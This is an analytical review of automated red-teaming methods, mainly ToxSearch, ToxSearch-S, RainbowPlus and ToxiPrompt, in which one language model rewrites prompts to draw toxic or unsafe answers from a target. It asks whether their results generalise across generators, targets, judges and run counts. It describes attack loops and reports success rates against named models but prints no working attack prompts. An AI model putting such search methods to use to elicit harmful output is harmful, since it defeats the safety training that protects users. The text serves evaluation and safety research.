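# Do adversarial prompt search results hold for other models? Prompt generators, target models and few runs

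## How adversarial prompt search works and what its results can claim

Adversarial prompt search is an automated method for finding inputs that make a language model produce harmful text. A program writes candidate prompts, sends them to the model under test, scores the answers for harm, and builds new prompts from those whose answers scored highest. It is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. People still do red teaming by hand, but they write prompts slowly and tend to try a narrow range of them.

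In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used only language models to run an early version of adversarial prompt search. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, wrote the prompts, and a second instance of Gopher, set up as a chat assistant, answered them. A smaller Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on a dataset of adversarial conversations, then classified each reply as offensive or not.

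Later systems keep these roles under various names. The prompt generator, which some papers call the attacker, writes or rewrites prompts. The target model answers them. The judge scores the answers and can be a classifier, another language model or a person. A pairing is one particular generator working against one particular target. Many studies run a few searches with a single pairing, which leaves it unclear how far their results apply to other models.

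### The search loop

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) describes a complete search of this kind, using an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of candidate prompts and improves it over many rounds. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, reduces the general scheme to selecting parents, varying them to get offspring, and deciding which candidates survive into the next round.

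ToxSearch starts with 100 questions sampled at random from 2,481 harmful questions in two public datasets. The target model answers each question once. The judge is Perspective API, a Google service that rates text from 0 to 1 on several attributes, of which ToxSearch uses toxicity. ToxSearch then labels questions that reach at least 70% of the best score so far as "elites" and drops those at or below 3% of it.

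Next the program picks parents, normally one elite and one ordinary prompt at random. If no new best prompt has appeared for several rounds, it takes more ordinary prompts to add variety, and if the average score is falling, it takes more elites. The prompt generator follows instructions to replace a word, paraphrase the question or merge two parents into one. The target answers the new prompts, the judge scores them, and the cycle repeats for 50 rounds. A run is one complete search, from the starting questions to the last round. The loop doesn't require access to the target's internal workings, so the method also suits models that outsiders can reach only by sending text.

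### What goes into a score

Write T(p) for the target's answer to a prompt p, and J for the judge's score of that answer. The search tries to

maximise F(p) = J(T(p)) over all prompts p.

The target samples its words with some randomness, so T(p) can be harmless on one run and harmful on the next, even though the prompt is the same. ToxSearch scores only one sampled answer per prompt, so F(p) is the score of a single draw, not the prompt's average.

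The target and the judge both appear in this formula, and the prompt generator does not. The generator matters all the same, because no search can try every prompt. It tries only some set V of prompts, and the number it reports is the highest J(T(p)) for p in V. That set depends on nearly everything in the experiment:

V = V(G, T, J, S, B, ω),

where G is the prompt generator, S the starting set, B the budget, and ω stands for all the random choices in a run. The generator writes the members of V. The target and the judge decide which of them become parents, and so they shape what the generator writes next.

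Shelar and Desell want to characterise the worst case over all allowed prompts, but the best prompt in V cannot have a higher average score than the best prompt overall. A search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. The bound is rough because a lucky answer can raise a recorded score above the prompt's average. A low bound may mean that the target is robust, but it may also mean that the generator is poor at the task or the budget is too small.

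The generator can also refuse. ToxSearch uses a safety-trained model as its generator, and some rewrites fail because the model refuses the instruction or does not follow it. Shelar and Desell attribute these failures to the generator's own alignment. A different generator would refuse different requests, which would result in a different V.

The starting set also affects which prompts a search finds. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) traced their top-scoring prompts back to the 50 starting questions. In one configuration, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9 came from a single question. They therefore treat the range of topics their search covered as dependent on the starting set.

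The judge determines what the score measures. Perspective API defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion, so a polite answer explaining how to commit fraud might well score low. The speciation study used a different judge, the "illicit" score from OpenAI's moderation service, so its scores are not on the same scale as those from ToxSearch. OpenAI can change the model behind the name the study used to call that service, so rerunning the same code later could use a different judge.

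Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, build much of this into their notation. They treat an attack method as a process that takes a source system, a set of prompts and a judge, and outputs a set of attacks. The source system is the model attacked during the search, which may differ from the model the researchers finally test. Any prompt generator is part of the process. The same named method can produce different attacks if one of these parts changes.

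### Architecture, family, size and safety training

Researchers often describe moving from one target model to another as a change of "architecture". Shelar and Desell, for example, evolve prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, and call Qwen and Mistral "cross-architecture" targets. The word "architecture" here covers several properties that can vary separately.

Architecture, in the strict sense, means the kinds of layer a network has and how information passes between them. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B have similar architectures, since all three are transformers that generate text from left to right. A model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5, is a group of models from one developer that share much of their design and training. Size is the number of parameters. Safety training is the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to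 decline harmful requests, for example by fine-tuning it on good answers or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B have nearly the same architecture and size, but they differ in developer, training data and safety training. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B belong to the same family but differ in size and, quite possibly, in safety training; in the ToxSearch experiments, the small Llama 3.2 models refused far more often than Qwen or Mistral did. So a result reported as "the prompts work across architectures" may be an effect of safety training. To separate the effects of architecture and safety training, a researcher would need models that differ in only one property, such as two copies of the same base model with different safety training.

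A full model name doesn't completely specify the target. Chouldechova and colleagues define the target to include its configuration: the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's text), the sampling settings and the maximum answer length. ToxSearch ran its target without a system prompt and with weights compressed to roughly 3 bits each. The speciation study ran the same Llama model at 8 bits. Both papers call the target Llama 3.1 8B, but the two systems may fail on different prompts.

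### Four claims a study might make

Suppose a search ends with a list of prompts and their scores. Its authors could go on to make any of these claims:

- Some prompt makes this model fail (an existence claim).
- This model fails at a certain rate (a rate claim).
- Search method A works better than method B (a method claim).
- The finding holds for other models (a generality claim).

An existence claim needs only one verified example. Someone has to confirm that the answer is harmful, because judges make mistakes, and record which version of the target gave it and under what settings. It does not matter how many runs the search took or how strong the prompt generator was. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming, as a kind of "existence proof", from most of their criticism. However, a search that finds no such example does not show that none exists.

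The other claims all go beyond what the study observed. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. The claim that the first rate is higher is descriptive, because it concerns only the people in the trial. The claim that the treatment will help other patients is inferential. The claim that it is superior is both inferential and evaluative, since survival may not be all that matters. Results from prompt searches can lead people to make the same inferential and evaluative claims, usually without identifying them as such.

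The usual figure for a rate claim is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge counts at least one permitted attempt as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once the researchers have stated what counts as success, which population of harmful goals they mean, and what the attacker may do. A high success rate is weak evidence about safety if few of the goals are clearly prohibited. In a benchmark by Chu and colleagues, ten prompts represented political activities that OpenAI prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one of them would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

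The success rate of prompts kept by an evolutionary search also does not estimate how often ordinary harmful requests would work. The search keeps prompts because they scored well, and many of them descend from the same parents.

To claim that one method works better than another, a study must at least test both with the same target, judge, goals, budget and rule for counting success. Dong and colleagues say a complete evaluation should report the target, threat model, evaluator, metrics, unit of cost, total budget, stopping condition and number of independent runs. This list is sound, but it doesn't include the prompt generator separately. If method A depends on long and delicate rewriting instructions, it may beat method B with a generator that follows them well and lose with one that does not. A claim that A works better than B should therefore name the generator and target, because otherwise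 it also covers models that nobody tested.

A claim that search results hold for other models can rest on either of two tests. In a replay, researchers try the prompts found on one target, unchanged, on another. This measures what Dong and colleagues call transferability, the effectiveness of an attack against models other than the one it was made for. In a fresh search, researchers run the whole loop again on the new target. Every old prompt might fail on the new model even though a fresh search finds working prompts just as quickly as before, and a reader who saw only the replay would then think the new model much safer than it is.

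### The limitation that ToxSearch-S declares

ToxSearch-S, a successor to ToxSearch, groups similar prompts into "species" so that the search keeps exploring several kinds of attack instead of settling on one. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, report that it reached higher toxicity and covered more topics than the original. Because they used one judge, one pairing of generator and target, and modest run counts, they write that "conclusions may shift across models, moderation systems, or annotation schemes".

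The items in that list weaken different claims. With Perspective API as the only judge, we can't tell how much the scores reflect the target's behaviour and how much they reflect the way the API defines toxicity. The small number of runs mainly weakens the claim about the search method. With five runs per condition, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of about 0.73, against 0.47 for the original. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared the two again with seven runs each and found no reliable difference in peak toxicity.

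More runs on the same pairing cannot show that the results hold for other models, because each run changes the random choices but keeps the same generator and target. In terms of the medical trial, ten runs on one pairing are ten measurements of one patient. They can establish that patient's condition precisely, but not how much patients differ. This pairing is also unusual because Llama 3.1 8B is both the generator and the target. If scores are high, the model may be good at writing attacks or bad at resisting them, and a study of this pairing alone cannot separate the two explanations.

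Shelar and Desell used this arrangement in all four of their studies from 2025 and 2026, with five to ten runs per condition, and they are open about it. In their speciation study, they call transfer to other target systems a separate question. For future work they propose several starting populations, longer budgets, a judge whose version stays fixed, repeated sampling of answers, independent safety judgments and several target models. These changes would vary or control S, B, J, ω and T, but they do not mention trying a different G.

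## Searches that keep the prompt generator fixed

A researcher can compare search methods, rewriting instructions or target models using only one prompt generator. But the results may depend on that generator, and it's impossible to tell how much without testing others. This problem is easier to see in ToxSearch than in most studies, because Shelar and Desell recorded how often their generator failed to produce a usable prompt.

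### The rewriting operators in ToxSearch

ToxSearch has twelve operators, each a fixed way of making a new prompt from old ones, called parents. Ten operators change a single parent, and two combine a pair. The program applies every operator in every round, so two parents lead to 22 attempts at a new prompt and three parents lead to 36. Shelar and Desell ran the whole 50-round search ten times, starting from the same 100 questions each time.

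Llama 3.1 8B was both the prompt generator and the target model. The generator had a system prompt that steered it towards adversarial rewriting and ran at a temperature (which controls how random the wording is) of 0.9, while the target ran at 0.7.

An output counts as invalid if the generator refuses, writes something other than a question, or does not follow the instruction properly. Some valid outputs duplicate existing prompts. Shelar and Desell report an elite rate and a conditional elite rate. The elite rate is the share of all an operator's outputs that become elites, and the conditional elite rate is the same share with invalid outputs and duplicates left out.

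They favour operators that make small changes, such as replacing one word, because these produced elites at a fair rate and changed scores only slightly. They advise sparing use of an operator that gives the generator the ten highest-scoring prompts and has it write a new one. That operator had the highest elite rate, at 8.3%, but 44% of its outputs were invalid. Its new prompts also scored 0.18 lower than the old ones on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 lower for the other operators.

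However, the score drops are not directly comparable, because the baselines differ. For the ten-best operator, Shelar and Desell measure the drop from the highest score among the ten prompts shown. For the other operators, they measure it from the single parent's score or the average of the two parents' scores. The stricter baseline explains at least part of the ten-best operator's larger drop. With every operator, the average new prompt scored lower than its baseline, so the search makes progress through the few higher-scoring prompts that selection keeps.

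### How far the ranking depends on the generator

The share of invalid outputs ranged from 0% to 55.7% across operators. The operator at 0% splits two prompts into sentences, uses a small language model to find pairs with similar meanings, and joins them, without calling the generator. Among the eleven operators that use the generator, the lowest rate was 4.8%.

The three operators that ask the generator for a single word had invalid rates of 5%, 13% and 28%. Most of those that ask for a complete new question had rates of about 40% or higher. A safety-trained model may supply one word more readily than a whole harmful question, but Shelar and Desell combine refusals and other failures into one rate, so their figures cannot confirm this. The operator that inserts typing errors had an invalid rate of 54%. In that case, a small, heavily compressed model may have handled the instruction badly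 rather than refused it.

The effect on the ranking follows from how the rates fit together. If i is the invalid share of an operator's outputs, d the duplicate share and c the conditional elite rate, then the elite rate e is roughly

e = (1 − i − d) × c.

The generator affects all three terms, but i most directly. Suppose another generator produced no invalid outputs, and its additional prompts became elites as often as the valid ones that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. The elite rate would then be e / (1 − i). The last column below shows this rate for eight of the twelve operators.

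| Operator | Invalid outputs | Elite rate | Elite rate with no invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt modelled on the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Antonym for one word | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Synonym for one word | 12.6% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| New word in a blanked-out position | 28.0% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Added theme | 39.3% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Inserted typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
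| Two prompts merged into one | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Matching sentences joined | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Antonym replacement drops from second place among the twelve operators to fifth. Its elite rate was twice that of inserted typing errors, but in the last column the two are almost equal. The real order with another generator could differ from this one, because the questions that Llama declined to rewrite may be more harmful than the ones it rewrote, and a generator that refuses less may write worse prompts. The calculation only shows that a change in the invalid rate alone can reorder the list.

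Shelar and Desell compared all 66 pairs of the twelve operators. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found significant differences in invalid rate for 34 pairs but in elite rate for only one, which barely passed the threshold. So ten runs were enough to tell which operators more often led the generator to produce invalid output, but not which ones found more elites.

The paper reports 38 differing pairs in another measure, the share of outputs that entered the population without becoming elites. This share also depends on the generator, since an invalid output cannot enter the population. It is hard to interpret as a sign of quality, because the paper marks low values as better in its table but praises high values in its text.

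Invalid outputs also reduce the number of prompts a search tries. About 30% of all attempts were invalid, when each operator's rate is weighted by how often the program applies it. A generator with no invalid outputs would have produced roughly 40% more prompts in the same 50 rounds, if duplicates stayed equally common. A study that sets its budget in rounds therefore tries fewer prompts with a generator that produces more invalid outputs.

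In their discussion of the operators, Shelar and Desell write that other models might follow the instructions better or refuse less. They also limit their preference for small edits to a fixed budget and an "instruction-tuned" generator. Their data support this narrower claim, but in the abstract they drop the limit and call small changes "reliable vehicles for systematic red-teaming".

### ToxSearch-S and the June 2026 follow-up

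ToxSearch-S keeps the operators and the pairing of ToxSearch but sorts the prompts into species. It groups prompts by a distance that gives 70% of the weight to the difference in their meaning and 30% to the difference in how Perspective API scores the answers. A new prompt joins the species whose leader, the highest-scoring member, is nearest, or goes into a reserve if no leader is near enough. A species holds at most 25 prompts and stops supplying parents after seven rounds without improving.

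Shelar and Desell first posted the results in January 2026 and published them in July in the companion proceedings of GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. Over five runs per condition, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of 0.73 against 0.47, but its advantage was limited to the highest-scoring prompts. The median score of the ten best prompts was 0.66 against 0.45, while the cutoff for the top 5% was almost identical, at 0.30 and 0.31. Shelar and Desell also mention a maximum of 1.0 for ToxSearch-S, which does not agree with the peak of 0.73.

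In their June 2026 follow-up, Shelar and Desell kept the same pairing, judge and pool of starting questions. They ran each condition seven times, with a limit of 1,000 scored prompts per run, and added a rival method from *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025).

This time ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak, ToxSearch came next and RainbowPlus had the highest. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.059 across the three methods), and the abstract describes the peak of ToxSearch-S only as "competitive" with the others. But the order of ToxSearch and ToxSearch-S had reversed since January. When every ToxSearch run is compared with every ToxSearch-S run, ToxSearch has the higher peak in about 78% of the pairs.

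All three methods did differ significantly from one another on a second measure. Shelar and Desell recorded the best score found so far after each of the 1,000 evaluations and added these values up. ToxSearch-S had the lowest total, which they describe in the abstract as "lower cumulative search pressure". Since the search is meant to find toxic answers, the low total means that ToxSearch-S spent more of its budget without a high-scoring prompt.

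RainbowPlus found toxic prompts that were more widely spread in meaning than those found by ToxSearch or ToxSearch-S, but ToxSearch-S found more separate clusters than RainbowPlus. ToxSearch-S did not differ significantly from ToxSearch on either measure of variety.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the reversal. The January comparison gave both methods 50 rounds. The June study stopped ToxSearch-S after 1,000 scored prompts but still let ToxSearch run for 50 rounds, which is about the same number of prompts. The June study also ran Llama at 8 bits per weight, while the original ToxSearch experiments used about 3, so the generator may have followed instructions differently despite having the same name. With so few runs, the reversal could also be due to chance. Whatever the cause, the two search methods changed order on a single pairing, without a change of model.

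RainbowPlus's lead over ToxSearch-S might grow or disappear with another generator. Shelar and Desell suggest that RainbowPlus gets its wider spread by rewriting prompts more freely, while ToxSearch-S moves in small steps that need a longer budget. Free rewriting relies more on the generator, and in ToxSearch the operators that required complete new questions had most of the highest invalid rates. Shelar and Desell describe their study as using a single generator and target based on Llama 3.1 8B. If that includes the RainbowPlus runs, they tested the method with a different generator from the one Dang and colleagues built it around, Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 3B.

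### Studies that vary the target

#### EvoTox

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTox, an earlier search on which ToxSearch modelled its ten-best operator. EvoTox keeps one parent prompt at a time. The generator rewrites it in several ways, an external scorer rates the target's answers for toxicity, and the prompt that drew the most toxic answer becomes the next parent. EvoTox outperformed the baselines with limited overhead. Human raters found its prompts natural, and experts judged the answers significantly more toxic than those to the starting prompts.

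Corbo and colleagues used five models, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, as both generator and target. This description fits two designs. If every generator is tested on every target, there are 25 pairings, and researchers can compare generators on the same target. If each model attacks only itself, there are five pairings, and generator and target always change together. A lower score for the largest model could then mean that it resists attacks better or that it refuses to write them.

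#### RainbowPlus

Dang and colleagues ran their method, RainbowPlus, on different target models with the same prompt generator. RainbowPlus sorts prompts into a grid by category of harm and style of attack. In each step, the program picks a prompt and a cell, and the generator, Qwen 2.5 3B, rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, estimates the probability that the target's answer is unsafe, and the program keeps every new prompt that scores above 0.6. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method by Samvelyan and colleagues, keeps only one prompt per cell.

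The first experiment compared the two methods on four target models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with six sets of starting prompts. Dang and colleagues measured the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, using a larger version of Llama Guard for the final count. Which model looked safest depended on the method. With Rainbow Teaming, it was Google's Gemma 2 9B by a wide margin, as 3% to 14% of prompts succeeded against it, compared with 36% to 47% against Llama 3.1 8B. With RainbowPlus, 83% to 87% of prompts succeeded against Gemma on five of the six sets, and Llama had the lowest rate of the four models on those five, at 70% to 76%.

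In the second experiment, Dang and colleagues ran new searches on twelve target models, using the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The attack success rate was 98% on Starling 7B and 79% on Llama 2 7B, but 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano.

RainbowPlus's reported average success rate across the twelve models is 81.1%, against 77.2% for the strongest rival, AutoDAN-Turbo. Nearly all of this lead comes from Llama 2, where RainbowPlus succeeded on 79.0% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 36.3%. Without Llama 2, the average lead shrinks from 3.9 percentage points to 0.3. On GPT-4.1 Nano, AutoDAN-Turbo did better, with 20.5% against 6.0% for RainbowPlus.

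Dang and colleagues could find this because they tested twelve targets rather than one. If they had tested only Llama 2, RainbowPlus would have appeared more than twice as effective as its rival. With only GPT-4.1 Nano, it would have appeared less than a third as effective.

Testing twelve targets does not show, however, whether the results would hold with another generator. Dang and colleagues attribute the poor result on GPT-4.1 Nano to the lack of a warm-up phase, in which a method refines its strategy before the test. The generator, which has 3 billion parameters, could also be too weak for that target. Telling these explanations apart would require a second generator. The comparison with AutoDAN-Turbo is also unclear, because that method comes with its own pre-trained attacker, so a difference in results could come from either the method or the generator. For the ten open models, Dang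 and colleagues also took the rival methods' figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the attacks.

#### ToxiPrompt

In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) built their prompt generator by adding a small set of weights to Llama 3.2 1B and training them in two stages. In the first stage, they rewarded prompts that differed from one another in wording and meaning. In the second, they sent each candidate prompt to a target several times and rewarded the generator based on the most toxic answer. The target in this stage was the model the generator was built from, Llama 3.2 1B.

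Lee and Lee combined diversity and toxicity into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. On Llama 3.2 1B, ToxiPrompt scored 0.779 and the best of four earlier methods scored 0.680, a gain of 14.6%. Toxicity alone rose by only 6.7%, from 0.610 to 0.651. If toxicity had stayed at 0.610 while diversity improved as reported, the combined score would still have risen by about 10%, so most of the gain came from diversity.

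Lee and Lee then report gains of "up to 55%" on other targets from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, "without re-tuning". The 55% is ToxiPrompt's largest advantage over the best rival on the same target, so it doesn't show that ToxiPrompt works better on new targets than on the one it was trained against. The advantage could be large because ToxiPrompt did well on that target or because the rivals did badly. The rivals were also trained against Llama 3.2 1B, so the other targets were new to them too.

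"Without re-tuning" also means that the generator was not trained against the new targets, so the test is closer to reusing the results of an earlier search than to running a new one. It shows that a generator trained against one small Llama model can be useful against other model families. It does not show whether the same training would produce an equally good generator from a Qwen or Mistral model, which matters more to anyone who wants to reuse the method with a different starting model.

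#### Models and judges compared

| Study | Prompt generator | Target models | Judge during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and follow-up (Shelar and Desell) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Perspective API |
| EvoTox (Corbo and colleagues) | Five models, 7 to 671 billion parameters | The same five | External toxicity scorer |
| RainbowPlus (Dang and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 3B | Four, then twelve | Llama Guard 3 1B |
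| ToxiPrompt (Lee and Lee) | Llama 3.2 1B with trained additions | Llama 3.2 1B, then other Llama, Qwen and Mistral models | Toxicity score of the target's answers |

ToxSearch also tried its finished prompts on six other models, but it did not run a new search on any of them.

### What a fixed generator isolates

Write Y(M, G, T) for the average result of search method M with generator G and target T. A study that compares methods A and B on a single pairing estimates

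Y(A, G₀, T₀) − Y(B, G₀, T₀).

Using the same generator and target for both methods is a sound way to compare them on that pairing, because neither method benefits from a stronger generator or an easier target. It also reduces variation from other causes, which makes differences between the methods easier to detect.

The difference between the two methods carries over to another generator only if the change affects both equally. The invalid rates in ToxSearch suggest that it may not. With a generator that often refuses, a method that asks mainly for single words loses few attempts, while one that asks for complete questions may lose half. Switching to a generator that refuses less often would then help the second method far more.

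Adding targets, as Dang and colleagues did, shows whether the difference between A and B holds as the target T changes. The generator G₀ stays the same throughout, so an average over twelve targets still covers only one generator.

Comparisons between targets are similarly limited, because G₀ may be bad at writing the kind of prompt that one of them is vulnerable to. The gap between 6.0% and 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano shows how much a target's apparent safety can depend on the attack.

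### One model in both roles

If the same model is both generator and target, researchers need to host only one model and can rule out an unusually strong attacker as the reason for their results. But safety training can make a model refuse both to write attacks and to answer them, so a change in that training could lower the score through both kinds of refusal.

Using the same model as prompt generator and target might also have an effect of its own, because a model may phrase prompts in ways that it handles unusually well or badly as a target. For example, its safety training might stop it from writing prompts that would expose its own weaknesses. Or its rewrites might suit the way it processes prompts better than another model's rewrites would. Both ideas are conjectures, and they predict opposite results.

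The RainbowPlus data weakly suggest that sharing a model family with the prompt generator does not make a target's results unusual. Qwen 2.5 7B, which shares the generator's family, has higher success figures than Llama 3.1 8B and lower ones than Mistral's Ministral 8B on all six sets of starting prompts. But the generator and this target are different sizes of Qwen, so the comparison does not test one model in both roles. With only one of the four targets from the generator's family, it could also miss a moderate effect in either direction.

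Two models, X and W, would be enough for a direct test. With the search method held constant and the generator written first, the effect of matching is

½ [Y(X, X) + Y(W, W) − Y(X, W) − Y(W, X)].

Each model appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign as generator, and likewise as target. Differences in general skill at writing attacks and general weakness in resisting them therefore cancel out, as long as their effects are additive. A positive result would mean that models are easier to attack with their own prompts, and a negative result that they are harder. The result would strictly apply only to X and W, but it would show whether the effect can be large enough to matter.

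The ToxSearch papers report only Y(X, X), where Llama 3.1 8B is both the prompt generator and the target. The other three combinations would need little preparation, because the ToxSearch-S program already takes the generator and the target as separate settings. In the June study, a run on four parallel workers took about four hours. Seven runs of each missing combination would take about three and a half days in total, if the second model ran at a similar speed.

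## What run counts, repeated sampling and the judge do to a score

Before asking whether a search result holds for other models, we should check whether repeating the search on the same model gives the same result. Each repetition changes the random choices and may also change the starting questions or the judge. In the ToxSearch studies, peak scores seem to vary almost as much between runs of one method as between methods.

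### Why runs count and prompts do not

One run yields hundreds of scored prompts, most of them descended from a few successful parents. A lucky find in an early round can fill the rest of the run with its variants. Because the prompts are not independent observations, more of them from the same run add little information about what the next run would find.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information is lost. If there are n prompts in total, m from each run, and the scores of prompts from the same run have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

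n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. In the original ToxSearch study, Shelar and Desell collected 437 distinct elite prompts from ten runs, or about 44 per run. These would be worth about 83 independent prompts if ρ were 0.1, and about 20 if it were 0.5. At the extreme of ρ = 1 they would be worth ten, the number of runs. Shelar and Desell do not estimate ρ, so ten is the only safe figure.

When Shelar and Desell compared rewriting operators, they treated each run as one observation, calculating each operator's rates separately for each run and testing the ten resulting values. For ToxSearch-S, however, they plotted the scores of all discovered prompts together, and the higher median of its ten best prompts comes from that plot. Those ten prompts could all be close relatives from one successful run.

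### What a handful of runs can establish

Suppose a study runs methods A and B five times each and ranks the ten peak scores. If the methods are equally good, every way of dividing the ten ranks between them is equally likely. There are 252 ways, and one method takes all five top places in only two of them. So if A's worst run beats B's best, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

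A rank test with three runs per method can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. There are only 20 ways to divide the ranks, so even if every run of one method peaks higher than every run of the other, p = 2/20 = 0.10. Five runs per method can reach the threshold, but only if one method has the higher peak in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairs of runs.

Studies that make many comparisons need more runs. Shelar and Desell compared 66 pairs of operators, so they lowered the significance threshold to 0.00076. The smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.002 with six runs per operator and 0.0006 with seven, so they needed at least seven runs per operator to find any difference, and they had ten.

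The number of runs also limits what a study can conclude about a failure it never saw. If a kind of failure occurs in a share q of all runs, the chance that none of five runs shows it is (1 − q)⁵, which is still 5% when q is 0.45. So after five runs without the failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 45%. Getting that bound below 5% would take 59 runs without the failure.

| Runs per method | Smallest possible two-sided p | Highest rate consistent with never seeing a failure | Expected highest peak, in standard deviations above the average peak |
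|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 63% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 45% | 1.16 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 35% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 26% | 1.54 |

The last column, which assumes that peak scores follow a normal distribution, shows why the highest score over several runs is a poor summary of a method. The highest score rises with the number of runs even if the method stays the same, so a researcher who runs a search ten times will tend to report a higher maximum than one who runs it five times. It is also unstable because it depends only on the best run.

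### The ToxSearch-S peaks

The peaks of 0.73 for ToxSearch-S and 0.47 for the baseline are each the highest score reached in any of five runs, so each comes from a single answer in a single run. Four of the five ToxSearch-S runs could have peaked below 0.47 without changing either number.

If the two methods were equally good, ToxSearch-S would still have had the higher maximum half the time. The size of the gap, 0.26, is stronger evidence than its direction, but to judge it we need to know how much peaks vary from run to run, and Shelar and Desell do not list the ten individual peaks. They write that ToxSearch-S "consistently" reached higher values, but they plot only the maximum over runs, which cannot show consistency. The p-value would be 0.008 if all five ToxSearch-S runs beat all five baseline runs, but the result would be far from significant if only one did.

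In the original ToxSearch study, the peak scores of ten runs with the same method, model and starting questions may have varied by at least 0.20. The runs produced 437 elite prompts that scored between 0.2786 and 0.6025 on Llama 3.1 8B, so the best run peaked at 0.60. An elite prompt must score at least 70% of the best score so far. If the 437 prompts were the elites at the end of each run, the one that scored 0.2786 came from a run that peaked at no more than 0.2786 / 0.7, or about 0.40.

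The baseline in the ToxSearch-S study is also ToxSearch, yet it peaked at 0.47 rather than 0.60. This difference of 0.13 between two sets of runs of the same method is half the size of the gain that Shelar and Desell claim for the new one. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the same temperatures, 50 rounds and the same rule for selecting elites. They may differ in several other ways:

| | ToxSearch | Baseline in the ToxSearch-S study |
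|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Runs | 10 | 5 |
| Starting questions | One fixed sample of 100 | 100 from the same datasets, possibly a different sample |
| Compression of the model | About 3 bits per weight | Compressed file format, level not given |
| Answers that look like refusals | No penalty described | Score multiplied by 0.85, at least in ToxSearch-S |
| Judge | Perspective API, late 2025 | Perspective API, by early 2026 |

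Neither the refusal penalty nor the number of runs can explain the whole difference. The penalty would only have reduced a score of 0.60 to 0.51. If the gap between the highest and lowest peaks in the first study was between 0.20 and 0.32, their standard deviation was probably between 0.07 and 0.11, and five extra runs would raise the expected maximum by no more than about 0.04.

With that much variation, chance could account for most of the remaining difference between the two baselines, but it would rarely produce a gap of 0.26 between two equally good methods with five runs each. This rough calculation suggests that ToxSearch-S had a real advantage under the conditions of the January study. But the estimate rests on an indirect reading of one paper, and the two methods ranked in the opposite order in the June study, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed advantage of 0.26.

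Small differences in settings can also have large effects. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, a method that appends a string of characters to a request and adjusts it step by step. They made reasonable changes only to details such as the template around the user's text, the filter for impossible inputs and the model's numerical precision, but the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Compressing the model to 8 bits lowered the rate from 77% to 71%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%.

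Each of these rates comes from 100 requests and a single configuration, so some of the spread may be noise. Unlike ToxSearch, GCG also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the same changes may affect ToxSearch differently. But both methods target the same model, and the ToxSearch runs used stronger compression and no system prompt.

### Ten runs from one set of questions

All ten ToxSearch runs started from the same 100 questions, drawn once from a larger pool. This makes it easier to compare operators, because none benefits from an easier start. However, the runs do not show how much the results depend on those questions.

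Suppose that peaks vary with a variance of σ²_S between sets of starting questions and σ²_R between runs on the same set. The average peak over ten runs on one set then has a variance of

σ²_S + σ²_R / 10.

Additional runs reduce only the second term. If each run had its own set of questions, the variance would be (σ²_S + σ²_R) / 10, and the spread among the ten runs would reflect both sources. A confidence interval from ten runs on one set reflects only σ²_R, so it applies only to searches that start with these 100 questions.

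The missing term could be large, because nearly half the ungrouped high scorers in one configuration of the later speciation study descended from a single question. A sample without that question might have led to quite different results. Shelar and Desell write that they sampled 100 questions from the pool for the ToxSearch-S study, but they don't say whether they drew a new sample for each run or gave both methods the same one. If the methods had different questions, that could explain part of the gap between their peaks.

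The number of goals sampled also limits how precisely a test can measure attack success rates. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar requests runs from about 42% to 58%. Many benchmarks have between 100 and 500 requests, and some studies use as few as 40 of those requests.

### How many attempts lie behind one success

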